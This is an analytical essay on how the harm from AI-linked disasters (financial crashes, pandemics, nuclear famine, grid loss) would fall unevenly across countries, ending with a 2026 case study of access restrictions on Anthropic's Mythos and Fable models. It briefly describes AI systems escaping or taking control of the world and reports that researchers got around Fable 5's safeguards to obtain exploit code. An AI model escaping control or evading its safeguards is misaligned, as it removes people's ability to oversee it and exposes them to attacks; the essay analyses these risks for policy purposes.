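Lost output would be much smaller than lost wealth. Gopinath calculates that a crash like the dot-com one would reduce American GDP by about 2.5 percentage points, purely because people who felt poorer would spend less. That is about $0.8 trillion a year, or roughly 4 cents for each dollar of wealth lost in her earlier estimate.

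Gopinath's figure also gives a rough idea of how the IMF's 1.3 points might be divided. The IMF weights countries by their output adjusted for local prices, which gives the United States about 15% of the total. An American loss of 2.5%, about twice the world average, would then account for about 0.4 of the 1.3 points, and the rest of the world would lose about 1.1% of its output. This estimate combines two separate calculations, and hers leaves out the fall in investment, so the American share could be larger.

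### The United States might absorb less than in 2008

In the 2008 crisis, the United States took losses that would otherwise have fallen on foreigners. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, Hélène Rey and Nicolas Govillot estimate in *Exorbitant Privilege and Exorbitant Duty* that the country transferred wealth equal to 19% of its GDP to the rest of the world between 2007 and 2009.

This money moved through changes in asset prices, not government payments. Foreigners had put much of their American savings into safe assets such as government bonds, while Americans had invested abroad in shares and companies. When markets crashed, the Americans' foreign shares fell sharply and the foreigners' bonds kept their value, so the amount the United States owed foreigners, minus what it owned abroad, grew much larger. The three economists see this as the price of a privilege, which is that in normal times the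 United States earns higher returns on its foreign investments than it pays to foreigners.

An AI crash could work in the opposite direction, because foreigners have since bought so many American shares. In 2025, foreigners' assets in the United States exceeded American assets abroad by 90% of US GDP. Gopinath attributes only about 50 percentage points of this gap to borrowing. The rest arose because the American shares that foreigners held rose in value. If those shares fell, the gap would shrink at the expense of foreign savers.

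A weaker dollar would add to foreign investors' losses. If American shares halved in price and the dollar fell by 10% against the yen, a Japanese pension fund's American shares would lose 55% of their value in yen. The dollar rose in the 2008 crisis because traders who had borrowed dollars to invest elsewhere were rushing to repay them. Many people say it rose because frightened investors moved money to the United States for safety, but GlobalCapital's *US and world economy at risk from AI bust* cites work by Brad Setser, of the Council on Foreign Relations, which found that foreign investors pulled money out of the country during the crisis. So foreign investors can't rely on a rising dollar to reduce their losses next time, especially if the trouble starts with American companies.

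These foreign losses would fall mostly on places with large pension funds, sovereign wealth funds or rich savers, such as Europe, Canada, Japan and the Gulf states. Most people in the poorest countries own no American shares, even indirectly.

### Where output fell in 2009

*The Cross-Country Incidence of the Global Crisis* (Lane and Milesi-Ferretti, 2011) compared countries' losses in the global financial crisis. Growth tended to fall more in countries that were richer, traded more, had run large deficits with the rest of the world, or had seen private borrowing rise quickly. Countries with large deficits also had to cut their spending by much more than their output fell, because foreigners stopped lending to them.

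Latvia had both the borrowing and the deficit, and its output fell by about 14% in 2009. Germany and Japan had neither, but demand for the cars and machinery they exported fell sharply, and both economies shrank by more than 5%. American output fell by about 2.6%. China's economy grew by about 9%, helped by a very large government spending programme.

These figures partly reflect how fast each economy was growing before the crisis. Between 2007 and 2009, American growth slowed by about 4.5 percentage points and world growth by 5 to 6, so the country where the crisis began slowed slightly less than the world as a whole. This gives the American government a weaker incentive to prevent such a crisis than Gopinath's wealth figures suggest, though still a far stronger one than it would have in a repeat of the 1918 flu, where r is 0.1.

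An AI crash could affect South Korea and Taiwan much as the last financial crisis affected Germany and Japan. Countries that depend on foreign loans would again be vulnerable, whatever their view of AI. *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* (后, 2026) describes the IMF's account of a broad fall in asset prices, in which investors move money to safer places. Governments in emerging markets then pay higher interest, and their currencies come under pressure. The IMF discusses this separately from an AI crash, but a large enough AI crash would probably cause it.

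### Hardship far from the crisis

In 2009, Shaohua Chen and Martin Ravallion of the World Bank projected that the financial crisis would leave 53 million more people living on less than $1.25 a day that year. World poverty was still falling, so these were mostly people who would otherwise have escaped it. The figure is a projection from growth forecasts, but it gives a sense of how many people could be affected in countries that had no part in American mortgage lending.

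Jed Friedman and Norbert Schady estimated that the crisis caused 28,000 to 50,000 additional infant deaths in sub-Saharan Africa in 2009, most of them girls (*How Many Infants Likely Died in Africa as a Result of the 2008–2009 Global Financial Crisis?*, 2013). They used the birth histories of 264,000 women in 30 African countries to estimate how much infant deaths had risen in the past when national income fell, then applied this relationship to the growth the region lost in the crisis. Nobody observed the additional deaths directly, and the estimate would be too high if governments or aid agencies protected families better than in earlier downturns.

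The Great Recession seems to have reduced deaths in the United States. Amy Finkelstein and colleagues, in *Lives vs. Livelihoods* (2024), compared areas where unemployment rose a lot with areas where it rose less. They estimate that a rise in unemployment as large as that recession's lowers the age-adjusted annual death rate by 2.3%, partly because factories and traffic pollute the air less. The comparison can't detect effects that were the same nationwide, so the true change could be different. But if the estimate is even roughly right, the American r for deaths in that crisis was below zero.

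The average American lost much more money in the crisis than the average African, but the deaths were in Africa. The other two kinds of disaster show a weaker contrast between where people lost money and where they died. If the American government had judged the crisis only by deaths among its own people, it would have had no reason to prevent it. But governments also fear unemployment and lost savings, which is why the American government fought the crisis so hard.

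An AI crash might be gentler on poor countries in some ways. A recession usually lowers the price of oil, which would relieve the energy importers that are struggling now, and a weaker dollar would make dollar debts easier to repay. Higher interest rates would counteract both effects, and rates can rise even without a crash. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) notes that if markets come to expect very fast growth from AI, real interest rates could rise before the growth arrives. Indebted governments would then pay more interest before they received the benefits. The paper adds that there is little sign of this in current interest rates.

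### When a disaster abroad hits American shares

The IMF's point about confidence gives the United States a reason to care about AI disasters that mostly kill foreigners. If an AI-enabled pandemic or cyberattack made investors doubt that companies could safely sell AI, Americans would lose money no matter where the victims lived.

Counting financial losses could greatly reduce the risk a host country would accept. In the earlier example of an American AI project, the United States would accept a pandemic risk of up to 39% if r is 0.25. If the pandemic also caused the crash in Gopinath's estimate, and the government counted all $20 trillion of lost household wealth, that limit would fall to about 8%, or about 11 times the world's limit instead of 48 times.

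Counting lost output instead gives a much weaker result. A 2.5% fall in one year's GDP adds only $0.8 trillion to the American loss, which lowers the limit from 39% to about 33%. Output is the better measure of harm, but a government facing millions of angry shareholders may respond to their lost wealth instead.

The restraint also depends on investors blaming AI. They might ignore a disaster in a distant country, or never learn that AI was involved. Companies with trillions of dollars at stake would have good reason to play down AI's role, and so would a government whose voters own the shares.

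## How does the pattern change as a disaster approaches extinction?

A repeat of the 1918 flu would kill about 1% of humanity. In a disaster of that size, a country's death rate can be many times the average, or zero. If almost everybody dies, no country's death rate can be far from the average.

### The limits on relative exposure

Let f be the fraction of humanity that dies, and s a country's share of the world's population. The country's relative exposure, r, is its own death rate divided by f. A death rate can't exceed 100%, so r can't exceed 1/f. The country's deaths also can't exceed the world's total, so r can't exceed 1/s. The upper limit on r is therefore the smaller of 1/f and 1/s.

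The lowest possible r is zero as long as all the deaths could occur in other countries. Those countries contain a fraction 1 − s of humanity, so if f is larger than that, some of the dead must come from the country itself, and the lowest possible r is (f − (1 − s)) / (s × f). For example, if 99% of humanity dies and all 82 million survivors are American, the other 258 million Americans, 76% of the US population, still die. The American r is then 0.76 divided by 0.99, or about 0.77.

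| Share of humanity that dies | Possible r, United States | Possible r, China |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 to 24 | 0 to 5.9 |
| 50% | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| 90% | 0 to 1.11 | 0.46 to 1.11 |
| 99% | 0.77 to 1.01 | 0.95 to 1.01 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

The upper limit on r falls much sooner than the lower limit rises. An r of 1.5, the American figure for Covid-19, is impossible if more than two thirds of humanity dies, but an r of 0.25 remains possible for the United States until almost 97% dies. As far as arithmetic goes, a disaster could spare a host country entirely and still kill about 96% of humanity if the host were the United States, or about 83% if it were China.

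But even a sheltered country loses more in a larger disaster. In the earlier example of an American AI project, a United States with r = 0.25 would accept up to a 39% risk of a pandemic that kills 50 million people. If the disaster would instead kill half of humanity, about 42 million Americans would die at the same r, and the US limit would fall to about 0.5%. The world's limit would fall to about 0.01%, so both would refuse a project with a 1% risk.

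### Famine after a nuclear war

Where a country would fall between these limits depends on how the disaster kills people. The best-studied case is nuclear war, in which hunger could kill far more people than the bombs. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Nuclear war would cause global famine and kill billions, study finds* (2022) summarises a study of this led by climate scientists there and at Rutgers University.

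The Rutgers and Boulder team used a climate model to calculate the cooling after six possible wars, then put the results into models of crops and fisheries. The five smaller wars are between India and Pakistan, and the largest is between Russia and the United States and its allies. The team calculated how much food each country would have in the second year, after it had eaten its stores, assuming that all international food trade had stopped.

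The table shows five of the six wars. The percentages are changes in available food compared with 2010, assuming people eat half of the grain that now feeds animals.

| Soot, million tonnes | 5 | 16 | 27 | 47 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People without food** | 0.26 billion | 0.93 billion | 1.4 billion | 2.5 billion | 5.3 billion |
| **World** | +14% | −6% | −17% | −37% | −77% |
| **United States** | +71% | −0.5% | −33% | −79% | −99% |
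| **China** | −2% | −41% | −60% | −82% | −99.6% |
| **India** | −1% | −0.2% | +3% | −18% | −65% |

The United States is one of the best-protected countries in the smallest war because it grows so much animal feed, but it becomes one of the worst hit as the war gets larger. Americans start with more food per person than Indians, so they can absorb a larger cut, but not a 79% cut. India loses less because it is closer to the equator, where the cooling does less damage to crops. These figures leave out the direct damage from the bombs, which would devastate India in the first five wars.

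The largest war would leave about 80% of people without food, based on the study's 2010 population figure of 6.7 billion. At that death rate, no country can have an r above 1.25, and the United States and China would both be very close to that limit. It would be mathematically possible for the United States to have an r of zero at the same global death rate.

A few countries could still feed themselves. Without trade, Australia would get almost half of its calories from wheat, which does well in the model because cooling helps in parts of the country that are now too hot for it. New Zealand would also suffer less than most. According to CU Boulder, Argentina and Australia would fare better than Canada and much of Europe, where starvation rates would be highest after a relatively small war.

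The number of deaths depends heavily on how people respond. The same team calculated that if people ate all the grain now fed to animals, wasted nothing and shared food equally around the world, there would be enough for everybody even with 47 million tonnes of soot. The 2.5 billion deaths in that scenario would therefore come from a failure to share and adapt. *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine* (Rivers et al., 2024) models a severe nuclear winter in which countries quickly switch to cold-tolerant crops, seaweed, greenhouses and protein that microbes make from natural gas. Many countries could then reduce the famine even without trade, and with trade there might be enough food for everyone.

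Adaptation could also make r much lower for host countries. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) finds that large food reserves would give the United States more time to build up alternative foods, and that the country might keep most of its industry running without trade. If this saved half of all Americans in the largest war, while other countries did no better than in the table, the American r would fall from about 1.25 to 0.65. But the analysis assumes undamaged infrastructure, which the United States wouldn't have if it had fought the war.

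Poorer countries would find it harder to adapt. Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, warns that they might still suffer malnutrition unless trade continued and they received a lot of aid. Rich northern countries would face the worst physical effects of a nuclear winter but are also the best equipped to respond, and it isn't clear which would matter more.

### How much soot?

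Scientists also disagree about whether a nuclear winter would happen. According to Jehn, estimates range from "impossible" to "guaranteed", largely because nobody knows how much of a modern city would burn. Researchers at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, expect much less soot to reach the upper atmosphere. Jehn objects that other scientists can't easily get the Los Alamos data and code to check this. But he also notes that many of the more pessimistic studies share the same climate data and come from a small group of researchers.

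The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, did no modelling of its own and didn't endorse either side. It explains that every step from explosion to famine adds uncertainty, so the estimated death tolls are much less certain than any one step.

The geographical pattern is probably more reliable than the death tolls. If enough soot did reach the upper atmosphere, high northern latitudes would cool most, and most of the world's major grain exporters are there. Jehn mentions a 2026 study that found the ground would also freeze deeply enough to disrupt drinking water across much of the Northern Hemisphere.

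### Farming without electricity or industry

A disaster that stopped industry would harm farming in a different way. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) estimated how far harvests would fall if the whole world lost its electricity. They used global data to model how yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat depend on fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, then removed these inputs. In the first year, when farmers still have some stocks and enough diesel for their tractors, yields fall by 15% to 37%, depending on the crop. Once the stocks run out, the losses grow to between 35% and 48%.

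The farms that use the most industrial inputs lose the most. Once stocks of these inputs run out, yields fall by almost 48% in North America and Oceania and 44% in Europe and South America, but only about 26% in Africa. Parts of Central Europe could lose 75%. Losses would probably be larger than this, because Moersdorf and colleagues left out problems such as seed shortages and assumed some transport would keep working. The African figure is particularly uncertain because they had to discard many African data points.

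Lost yield is a poor measure of hunger, so the larger losses in the United States don't necessarily make it more exposed than Africa. North America exports a lot of grain and feeds a lot more to animals, so it could lose half of its harvest and still produce enough for its own people, if it could distribute the food. Many African countries have much less to spare and depend on imports. As with financial crises, the places that lose the most production may not have the most deaths.

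*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) models the effect on those imports of a loss of industry and of a nuclear war that produces 37 million tonnes of soot. It assumes that each country's exports fall by the same percentage as its yields. The two disasters have a similar effect on the typical country's wheat yield, but most countries lose 25% to 50% of their food imports after the loss of industry and 50% to 100% after the nuclear war.

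How unevenly a disaster harms countries depends on how it does its damage as well as on its size. Every country uses some industrial inputs, so a loss of industry reduces crop yields fairly evenly. Nuclear winter, however, almost stops wheat farming in some of the largest exporters and leaves Australia as the only major exporter.

Import losses could be worse than these estimates in both cases, because the model excludes export bans. A government whose own people are hungry would very likely keep its grain at home. A ban would help exporting countries, including the United States if industry were lost, but leave importers with even less.

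### Could AI cause disasters this large?

Moersdorf and colleagues list coordinated cyberattacks as one possible cause of a worldwide loss of electricity, and AI could make such attacks easier. But attackers have so far caused only limited blackouts. To do the damage in the model, they would have to disable grids on several continents and keep them down for more than a year. An electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion could do this by destroying large transformers, which take 12 to 24 months to replace. Engineers could usually repair corrupted software much sooner, and Ukraine ran its grid by hand after Russian cyberattacks. To have a similar effect, a cyberattack would need to destroy equipment or keep disabling it.

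An engineered pandemic could also stop industry if it was so deadly that people refused to go to work, which would take a disease much worse than Covid-19. The harm would then come partly from the disease and partly from the failure of power, transport and farming, so people in a country that escaped infection could still go hungry.

The link between AI and nuclear war is less direct. The review *Extinction of the human species* mentions new technology that might upset the strategic balance between nuclear powers. AI might do this, for example, by helping one country find another's missile submarines or by giving a false warning of an attack. Political leaders would still have to decide to use the weapons, unless they had handed that decision to a machine. The review describes nuclear war as unlikely to cause extinction directly, so even the largest war in the table would probably be survivable.

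AI could fairly plausibly cause a large disruption of infrastructure, but a worldwide disruption lasting years is much more speculative. Nuclear famine is better evidence of how unevenly a disaster could kill most of humanity than of what AI is likely to do.

### Refuge countries

If some countries could survive almost anything, their governments would have less to fear from a disaster that killed most other people. Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide?*, reviewed 152 documents on which places would cope best with nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, cyberattacks, pandemics and other catastrophes. They found no country safe from all these catastrophes. Australia came up most often as resilient, followed by a group that included New Zealand, Switzerland, Japan and Argentina.

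This is a count of mentions, so it partly reflects which countries researchers choose to study. Jehn and colleagues acknowledge that much of the work on Australia and New Zealand comes from a small group interested in those two countries.

Even the best refuges have serious weaknesses. Australia and New Zealand need imported fuel and medicine, and Australia's alliance with the United States could make it a target in a nuclear war. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* finds that New Zealand's current production of frost-resistant crops could not feed its whole population after a nuclear war. The calculation excludes food waiting for export, mostly milk powder and frozen meat, but that would last only a short time.

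Some features that protect a country in one disaster put it at risk in another. An island can close its borders to an infection but is far from help if its power fails. A large industrial base can make new kinds of food when crops fail, but it depends on electricity and computers. So a government that doesn't know which disaster is coming can't be sure its country is a refuge.

The countries that decide about frontier AI are also not among the most promising refuges. Both host countries have nuclear weapons and are therefore likely targets, and Jehn and colleagues list both among the places at particular risk in a nuclear winter. China is better placed for a loss of infrastructure, because it has many of the features that help a country cope, though not democracy. Australia and New Zealand together have about 0.4% of the world's people, so even if they escaped a disaster completely, the average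 r elsewhere would rise only from 1 to 1.004, which would hardly change anyone else's incentives.

### Leaders who expect to survive

Nuclear strategists have argued for decades about whether danger to their own country makes leaders more careful. In the 1980s the astronomer Carl Sagan argued that an American first strike could ruin the United States even if the Soviet Union barely retaliated, because smoke from Soviet cities would cool the whole world. Scientists now call this "self-assured destruction" (Ross, 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*). The physicist Edward Teller, who supported American nuclear superiority, replied that the climate effects were too uncertain to predict.

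This was in effect a disagreement about the attacker's r. If little soot reaches the upper atmosphere, a successful first strike mostly kills people in the country it hits, and the attacker's r is close to zero. If a lot of soot gets there, the attacker may suffer more than the average country. A government that expects little soot to reach the upper atmosphere has much less reason for restraint.

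It's hard to show that such beliefs have changed what leaders do. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", but each also faced thousands of the other's warheads, which was reason enough to avoid war. There is better evidence that governments can fail to examine the danger to their own people. Ross reports that the US Department of Defense limited its assessments of nuclear strikes to immediate effects such as blast and local fallout. An official who relied on those assessments would have no estimate of how many Americans might starve.

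Leaders may also expect to survive even if their country doesn't. Presidents have bunkers, and the head of an AI company could move to New Zealand. This expectation would weaken the argument that developers will be careful because they would die too. But a bunker gives much less protection from a long disaster. *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* (Shi et al., 2025) estimates that maize production would take 7 to 12 years to recover from a nuclear war. Few private stores would last that long, and the people inside would eventually need doctors, spare parts and somebody to grow food. Even so, leaders who wrongly expect to be safe may take the same risks as if they were right.

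### Losing control without mass death

AI systems could also take lasting control of the world without killing many people. Deaths would then be the wrong measure of r, because the main loss would be people's ability to run their own affairs.

No government would clearly be spared. If AI systems controlled the world's economy and weapons, the American and Chinese governments would lose their power along with every other government, and they might lose more because they have more now. If we count each person's loss equally, r is 1 everywhere, as it is in extinction. Roussel and colleagues' model of an AI race, in which both states suffer equally from a loss of control, is therefore more realistic for this outcome than for a pandemic.

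A partial or temporary loss of control could affect countries less evenly. The United States has most of the world's known AI computing power, so systems that escaped control would quite likely be running in American data centres. American companies and agencies might be the first to lose control of their own operations, but the American government would be in the best position to switch the systems off. If it did, countries that rent computing power from American companies could lose services their hospitals or banks depend on, with no say in the timing. A country that used little AI might keep running its own affairs for longer, but if the systems were capable enough to take over elsewhere, that independence would last only as long as they had no reason to interfere.

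A host government could also believe that powerful AI systems would stay loyal to it. If they did, humans would still be in control, but the government might be able to dominate every other country, and its officials would have much less to fear than foreigners. If they did not, the government would lose control too. A government that expects loyalty will treat the project as a danger mainly to its rivals, and may take a risk it would refuse if it understood that its own power was at stake.

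## Can the countries that build AI protect themselves and leave others exposed?

A government that fears a disaster can turn to prevention, which here means measures that lower the danger for everyone, such as stopping a company from releasing a model that would help people make pathogens. It can also turn to self-protection, which means measures that lower only its own country's losses, such as a national stockpile of masks.

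The distinction goes back to the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker, who in 1972 compared spending that makes a loss less likely with spending that makes it smaller. (They called these "self-protection" and "self-insurance", so the labels here differ from theirs.) They were studying one person's choices, so they didn't need to consider who else benefited, but that matters a lot between countries. If the United States makes a pandemic less likely, Bolivians are safer too, but an American stockpile of masks doesn't protect them.

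Stockpiles can't protect anyone from extinction, so a government can save its own people only by preventing the disaster, which also saves everyone else. If the disaster is survivable, the government can instead buy protection for them, which lowers its relative exposure, r, and gives it less reason to pay for prevention.

Suppose there is a 2% chance of a pandemic that would kill 50 million people, spread across countries in proportion to population, and each life is valued at $10 million. The expected loss is $10 trillion for the world and $415 billion for the United States. The American government can halve the probability of the pandemic for $150 billion. It can cut American deaths by three quarters for another $150 billion, with no effect on deaths elsewhere.

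| $150 billion spent on | Expected gain, United States | Expected gain, world |
|---|---|---|
| **Prevention alone** | $207 billion | $5 trillion |
| **Self-protection alone** | $311 billion | $0.3 trillion |
| **Prevention, after self-protection** | $52 billion | $4.8 trillion |

If prevention were the only option, the United States would pay for it, because it would cost $150 billion and save Americans $207 billion. But self-protection is better value for the country. Once the country has it, r falls from 1 to about 0.26, and prevention would save Americans only a third of what it costs, so the government turns it down even though it is worth $4.8 trillion to the world.

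These prices are invented, and the result depends on them. If prevention cost $40 billion, the United States would buy both. So self-protection mainly discourages expensive kinds of prevention, such as giving up a profitable AI project.

A country that protects itself can also make other countries safer or less safe. Vaccinated travellers carry less disease abroad, but a country that buys up scarce doses, as rich countries did in 2021, leaves fewer for everyone else. Strong defences may also divert attackers to less protected countries. Whether a host country's defences help or hurt foreigners therefore depends on the case, and the best recent example is access to AI for cyber defence.

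### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public until the company had safeguards that could block the most dangerous uses. Instead, it gave the model to selected defenders so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026).

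All 11 outside organisations that Anthropic named as launch partners are American. They include Microsoft, Apple, Google, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports free software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic didn't name them in the announcement.

Several American banks had access to Anthropic's Mythos model by 21 April, when Anthropic was still planning to give European banks access, according to The Star's *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026). Germany's chief banking supervisor, Michael Theurer, urged European governments to ask Anthropic or the United States for access, as The Next Web reported in *Europe’s finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model*. No euro-area government had access when the finance ministers discussed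 the problem on 4 May.

By then the White House had spent several weeks blocking Anthropic's proposal to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos. The Next Web's *Europe’s finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks* gives two official reasons: more users meant more chances of misuse, and the secure facilities and monitoring for a larger group didn't exist yet. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency was already using Mythos, and the US Treasury had asked to use it to look for flaws in its own systems. The US government seems to have been protecting itself while keeping a defensive tool from its allies.

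But the official worry was reasonable, because unauthorised users had got into Mythos through private channels soon after the launch. Not every foreign regulator wanted fast access either. Switzerland's financial regulator warned that giving banks immediate, broad access to Mythos could overwhelm the teams that respond to security incidents.

The restriction eased on 2 June, after eight weeks. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new partners based in more than 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way protects many people per partner but favours large suppliers over, say, the central bank of a small country. Anthropic didn't list the countries, so it isn't clear whether any are poor.

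### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that blocked requests useful to attackers, along with many harmless requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few Glasswing partners.

Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was disabling both models for every customer, Americans included, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

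Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions in his letter, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026). But he cited two legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. One lets the department put temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

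Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later defended the decision before Congress. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying that it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not, as some had suspected, on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He confirmed that other departments hadn't reviewed the order and said the law didn't require them to.

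Amazon did play a part. Its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download, could find the same flaws. It also reports that all the models Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so the claim is fairly easy to check. The administration thought Anthropic had failed to take the concern seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

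If we accept the government's reason, the directive was a form of prevention. Keeping a powerful hacking tool away from Russian military intelligence protects Ukrainian power stations as well as American ones. The directive also cost an American company money and left American defenders without the new models, both of which a purely self-protective policy would have avoided.

The choice of whom to exclude is harder to explain. The rule Lutnick cited concerns particular countries, but he barred every foreigner, including security teams in allied countries. One practical argument for a broad ban is that a spy can work through a company in a friendly country. Mayer Brown's lawyers agree that the model's reported abilities give the concern about foreign military intelligence a factual basis, but they call a licence requirement for every foreign person in the world unprecedented.

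Dislike of Anthropic may also have mattered. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the order as further punishment for a company that had refused the Pentagon's contract terms. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, couldn't tell whether the motive was punishment or extreme caution about national security. He also pointed out that the same administration wanted to sell advanced AI chips to China. If either explanation is right, the episode is weak evidence of how a government weighs harm to foreigners.

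### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 restriction. He kept the right to change the list at any time. All the approved organisations were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The European Union had just spent weeks negotiating with Anthropic for access to Mythos, and had lost it within days of being offered it.

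On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It was still working with the government on restoring its foreign partners' access to Mythos 5. Since October security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models.

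So the directive itself favoured American defenders for a fairly short time. For the first two weeks, neither Americans nor foreigners could use the new models, though Techzine reports that some Glasswing members could still use the older Mythos Preview throughout. The United States had a longer advantage, which attracted less attention, in the eight weeks before 2 June, when the organisations with access to Mythos Preview were mostly American, as far as anyone can tell.

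Those eight weeks could matter because defenders have limited time to repair their software before other companies have similar models. In June Anthropic expected many companies to have them within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Defenders would then have had 8 to 14 months from 7 April. An organisation that had to wait eight weeks for access would have lost between an eighth and a quarter of that time.

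There is little sign that having Mythos made the American government more relaxed about prevention. On 2 June the president signed an executive order asking companies to submit their models for testing before release, and ten days later Lutnick took a model off the market. But the testing is voluntary, and lobbying reportedly shortened the period from 90 days to 30. The episode doesn't show what would happen if self-protection worked very well, because no American official could have believed in June that the country was safe from cyberattacks.

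Washington could do the same again. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". It is unclear whether the courts would allow it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who sends a question to a model over the internet receives an answer, not the technology, so export law may not apply. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on similar grounds.

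### How other countries responded

The episode confirmed an existing fear among middle powers, countries with some international influence but no frontier developers of their own. Canadian prime minister Mark Carney cited it before the G7 summit as a warning against relying too much on American technology, according to The State of AI. At the summit, there was talk of giving "trusted partners" access to the most capable models. This would help the countries included, but Chatham House expects it to increase other countries' fears of a cybersecurity gap.

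Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger working together. Its experts want those countries to use the United Nations' talks on AI governance as a base for cooperation, both to build AI with limited resources and to prepare for a crisis that hits them all. This makes practical sense, because if one country's experts find a flaw in hospital software, every country that uses the software can fix it, and a group bargaining for access has more to offer than any member would alone.

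But each member can be tempted away. Chatham House itself expects American allies to compete for access, and a government that gets a private offer has less reason to keep bargaining as part of the group. In other advice to middle powers, Chatham House suggests that they trade specialised capabilities for guaranteed long-term access to models, and says that for many of them the most coherent strategy is to align with either the United States or China. This may well be best for each country individually, but it would leave countries with nothing to trade in a weaker position.

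Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, also recommend that middle powers find something the United States needs, especially a step in the AI supply chain that few others can perform. How much this matters depends on the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives, which they call the frontier premium. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States will have the reason and the ability to keep the best models for itself and a few partners. If the gap is small, a country can lose access to the best models without much harm.

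Allies kept cooperating with the United States during the dispute. Around 22 June, with the ban still in force, the security agencies of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand jointly warned that AI could outpace existing cyber defences within months (The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026)). So four allies that couldn't use the new models were still receiving shared advice on how to defend themselves, and helping to write it.

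African governments had worried about dependence for longer. Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya have all published draft AI policies since January 2025 that describe reliance on American technology companies as a threat to their security, according to iAfrica. South Africa reached the same conclusion in a draft that it withdrew because AI tools had invented some of its citations. These governments mostly want better terms from foreign companies, more local expertise and control over their data. Rachel Adams of the Global Center on AI Governance told reporters that digital sovereignty can't mean complete independence from global supply chains, which seems right for countries that rely on American companies for most of their computing power.

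Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment is more pessimistic, arguing in an interview with Reed (2026) that most countries outside the United States and China will by default get all of the risk from AI and almost none of the benefit. His forecast is about whole economies, and it is too strong for cyber defence in 2026, because much of what Mythos found has already helped people who never had access to the model.

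### Did anyone suffer from the delay?

No one has publicly traced an attack or loss to a defender's lack of access to Mythos or Fable. Axios says the shutdown has "stunted" the cyber capabilities of American allies, but doesn't give an example.

This doesn't prove that the delay was harmless. If a European bank loses data next year through a flaw that Mythos would have found in April, nobody is likely to connect the breach to the delay. Companies also tend not to disclose how attackers got in.

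Still, there are reasons to think any harm was small. Defenders could use other good models throughout, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic says the slow part is now checking, reporting and fixing flaws, so another organisation with the same model would have added flaws to an already long queue. And in the rise in attacks that Britain reported in the autumn, attackers mostly used weaknesses that defenders already knew about and could have fixed without Mythos.

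### Why the host can't keep the protection to itself

The Linux Foundation is American, but people around the world use Linux. Mythos Preview found several flaws in Linux that together let an ordinary user take complete control of a computer. It also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video. The maintainers have fixed all of these. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser after one round of testing. Anyone in the world can install the fixes, including people in China, whose military intelligence was one of the dangers Lutnick's order was meant to address.

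This makes defensive AI very different from a vaccine. A dose given to one person can't be given to another, but a repair to shared software costs almost nothing to copy. An American company that repairs the software to protect itself therefore also protects its users in Kenya. In the terms of the earlier example, the company's self-protection also provides some prevention to the world for free.

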